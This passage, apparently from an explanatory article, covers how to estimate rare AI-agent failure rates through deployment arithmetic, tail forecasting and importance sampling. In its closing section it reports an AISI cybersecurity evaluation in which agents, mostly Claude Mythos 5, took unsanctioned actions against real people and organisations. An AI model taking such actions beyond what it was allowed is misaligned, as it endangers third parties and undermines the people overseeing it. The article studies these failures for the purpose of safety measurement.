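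The mix of tasks in the test must match the mix in use. *SCARCE* (2026) presents a method for estimating rare failures in a population of users, a given fraction of whom are trying to make the model misbehave. Suppose the agent fails with 2% of hostile customers and never with others. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 50,000 if one customer in 1,000 is hostile, and 1 in 5,000 if one in 100 is. With one hostile customer in 1,000, a test of 2,995 runs would include only about three of them.

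The grader must also detect the failure when it happens. The program that graded the Davis task compares records and checks for two amounts of money, so it would pass a run in which the agent also told her another customer's address. If a grader detects only one in five such failures, n clean runs limit the failure rate to 15/n, so 2,995 clean runs show only that it is below 0.5%.

### Test size against deployment size

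Suppose the agent refunds the wrong customer once in 10,000 conversations. The shop tests it 1,000 times and then uses it for 100,000 conversations. The chance that the test is clean and that use brings at least one failure is

0.9999^1,000 × (1 − 0.9999^100,000) = 0.905 × 0.99995

or about 90%. On average, ten customers' refunds will go to someone else.

The clean test, read correctly, puts an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, so the shop could still expect as many as 300 failures in 100,000 conversations. To lower that bound to one expected failure, the shop would need about 300,000 clean runs, three times the number of conversations it is worried about.

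A Bayesian calculation can give the chance that all 100,000 conversations will be clean, but the answer depends heavily on the prior. After 1,000 clean runs, the chance is about 1% with a uniform prior and about 10% with the Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that puts more weight near 0 and 1. The test can't show which prior is right, because they differ most at failure rates too low for 1,000 runs to detect.

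Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, apply the same arithmetic to rare kinds of input. If a risky kind makes up a share ε of all inputs, the chance that a test of m inputs includes none and a deployment of N inputs includes at least one is

(1 − ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ] ≈ e^(−mε) × (1 − e^(−Nε))

In the "hidden-mode regime", the expected number of failures is far below 1 in the test (mε) but about 1 or more in deployment (Nε). Suppose about one prompt in 100 million would probably get a chat model to do something it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would have a 99% chance of including none of these prompts, while a deployment of ten billion would include about a hundred.

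A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean that every conversation carries a tiny risk, or that one kind of conversation in 10,000 always goes wrong. Running the same tasks more times can reveal the first problem, but the shop can find the second only by testing new requests.

### Forecasting from near misses

A test without failures can still show that some inputs came closer to failure than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to forecast failures at a scale too large to test. For each test query, they measure the *elicitation probability* p, which is the chance that the model's output shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert it to a score,

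ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and look at how the share of queries above a given score, S(ψ), shrinks as the score rises. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores lie close to a line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores. They then estimate the score that one query in n exceeds as −(ln n + b)/a and convert it back to a probability.

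If the line holds, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent of p by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, about one in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴ and about one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75, and the forecast repeats that factor:

| Number of queries | Exponent | Highest p to expect | Source |
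|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% | test |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% | test |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% | forecast |

If the evaluator had run each of the 1,000 queries once, the test would almost certainly have shown no failures. Yet the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 queries will trigger the behaviour about one time in 50. To find the chance of at least one failure across the deployment, the evaluator draws a failure probability p for every query from the measured and forecast values and calculates 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

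Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries from samples of 100 to 1,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was still large, at 1.7 powers of ten compared with 2.4 for the bell curve. If that average covers the same forecasts as the factor-of-ten result, the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of several thousand on average. Many of these errors were in probabilities too small to matter much in use.

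Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking and similar answers to multiple-choice questions when developers gave it different instructions. The forecast of the highest p was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. They acknowledge that a model's quiz answers may not predict what it would do as an agent.

Measuring p is also harder for agents. For a fixed piece of text, an evaluator can calculate p exactly from the model's probabilities for each token. An agent's trajectory also depends on what its tools and customers reply, so the evaluator has to estimate p from repeated runs. 100 runs of a task are too few to measure a p of 1 in 10,000. When Jones and colleagues estimated p by repeated sampling, they used 100 outputs for each query, or 500 when too few queries had shown the behaviour. They left out substances for which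 the behaviour was already common.

### When a rare kind of query is missing

The line describes only the kinds of query that produced the ten highest scores. Suppose that in the example above, one query in 20,000 is of a kind that triggers the behaviour half the time. There is a 94% chance that the 1,000 test queries include none of these and the 100,000 queries in use include at least one. In that case, the forecast is still about 2%, but the true worst case is 50%. Testing more queries of the common kinds would make the line more precise but would not correct this error.

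Schwarzer and Niekum show that when no kind of query is missing from the test, the forecast is usually too high, which is the cautious direction. When the true tail is exactly straight and the deployment is 100 times the size of the test, the average forecast equals the highest score expected in a deployment 4.6 times larger than the real one. Curvature in the tail can push the forecast up or down, but a missing kind of query always pushes it down.

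They found such underestimates with real prompts, which were marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one set, chosen because the error was large, the forecast from 250 test prompts was too low by a factor of about 60 for the other 2,050. The cause could be a kind of prompt missing from the test, a curved tail, or both.

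They address this by training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test and a large deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a simple grid world where an agent must avoid traps, the training reduced the squared error on new sets by a factor of 14. In a game where a language model must keep a password secret, it reduced the error by a factor of about 60.

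But an accurate forecast doesn't make a model safe. In one version of the password game, without the recommended safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The model became more predictable partly by leaking more. The training also requires large sets of inputs that include rare kinds, so it can't protect against any kind the developers have never collected.

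### Oversampling likely trouble

If the evaluator can guess where failures are likely, *importance sampling* makes them easier to measure. Earlier, it meant changing the agent and reweighting its runs. The evaluator can also keep the agent unchanged, run risky requests more often than they occur in use, and give each result the weight

share of such requests in use / share of such requests in the test

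Suppose 1% of the shop's customers share a name with another customer. The agent refunds the wrong person in 5% of conversations with these customers and never in other conversations, so its true failure rate is 0.05%. In 2,000 runs with customers in their usual proportions, the shop should expect one failure on average and has a 37% chance of seeing none.

Now suppose customers with shared names make up half the test. Their runs have a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and the rest have a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The shop expects 50 failures, which give an estimate of

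50 × 0.02 / 2,000 = 0.05%

The standard error is 0.007 percentage points, compared with 0.05 for the natural mix. Without oversampling, the shop would need about 100,000 runs to match that precision.

The estimate will be wrong if the weights are wrong. If shared names actually occur in 3% of conversations, the true rate is 0.15%, but the shop will still report 0.05% with the same small standard error. More runs would shrink the standard error without correcting the estimate.

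A poor guess about which requests cause failures can make the test miss some failures entirely. Suppose another kind of request makes up 1% of real use but only 1 in 10,000 of the test runs, so each such run gets a weight of 100. A test of 2,000 runs has an 82% chance of including no such request, in which case the estimate leaves out its failures. If one does appear and fails, it adds 5 percentage points to the estimate. The estimate is still right on average, but it is usually too low and occasionally far too high. Yang and colleagues call this problem "under-coverage". Their own method needs a safeguard against it, because training a copy of a model to produce a rare event more often can concentrate the probability on a few easily found versions of the event.

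If the test leaves out a kind of request that can fail, the estimated failure rate is too low even on average. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) guard against both problems by drawing a fixed share λ of the test from the natural mix. No weight can then exceed 1/λ, which is 10 if a tenth of the runs come from the natural mix.

Kim and colleagues also used earlier results to choose what to oversample. They used school mathematics questions whose names and numbers could be changed, and counted a failure when most of several answers to a question were wrong. Their program starts with random values, finds which ones appear in the failures, draws those more often and repeats. This works well when failures are concentrated. For example, about 82% of one model's failures on a question about juggling balls occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

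In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer model calls than uniform sampling for the same precision. It also distinguished between models that all scored above 99.9%. On one question template, for example, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B 0.061%. But the program needs some failures to learn from, and Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template where failures were too rare to measure.

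Other recent work applies similar ideas to a model's replies to a fixed prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports estimating the probability of harmful replies with 5% of the samples that ordinary sampling would need. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of building an altered one. They use signals from inside the model to identify partly written replies that look more likely to end in the rare event, and regularly shift effort towards them. There is a strong case for using such methods on agents, whose rare mistakes can delete data or move money, but the evidence so far comes mainly from text and mathematics questions.

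Schwarzer and Niekum also raise the practical objection that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous, even in a test. The shop can safely let its agent refund imaginary customers, but an evaluator whose agents can access the real internet has to consider who else a failure could affect.

### Counting the failures that do appear

In July 2026, agents in a routine cybersecurity evaluation at AISI took unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, lists 19 such actions in 122 runs of seven models and reports no evidence that they caused harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the number of affected runs for its model, Claude Mythos 5.

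| Model | Runs | Unsanctioned actions | Runs with at least one | Share of runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 | 9 | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 | 1 | 2.9% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| **All** | **122** | **19** | **10** | **8.2%** |

The run is the right unit for a failure rate. The actions within a run are not separate trials, because an agent that has taken one unsanctioned action is likely to take more. Dividing 19 actions by 122 runs gives 16%, almost twice the share of runs with any unsanctioned action. The number of actions does give some indication of how far the agents went.

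Pooling the models is also misleading. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol together had 10 affected runs out of 78, or 13%, which is far below the observed rate for Mythos 5 and far above the observed rate for Sol. The pooled figure would have changed if AISI had run the models in different proportions, even if neither model's behavior changed.

AISI reports that later agents found and used things that an earlier one had left online, and that most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity. The runs were therefore not independent, and the nine affected runs of Mythos 5 provide less evidence than nine separate occurrences would. Calculated as if the runs were independent, the 95% Wilson intervals are 11% to 35% for Mythos 5 and 0.5% to 15% for Sol, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference. The interval for Mythos 5 should be wider than this, and the p-value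 higher.

The rates also apply only to unusual conditions. AISI allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task seem impossible within the rules, although agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs without that mistake. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

The clean record of the other five models is weak evidence that they are safer than Mythos 5. If their 44 runs were divided about evenly, each model had about nine. Even if the runs were independent, nine clean runs would give an upper limit of 28% on a model's failure rate, which is higher than the rate observed for Mythos 5.
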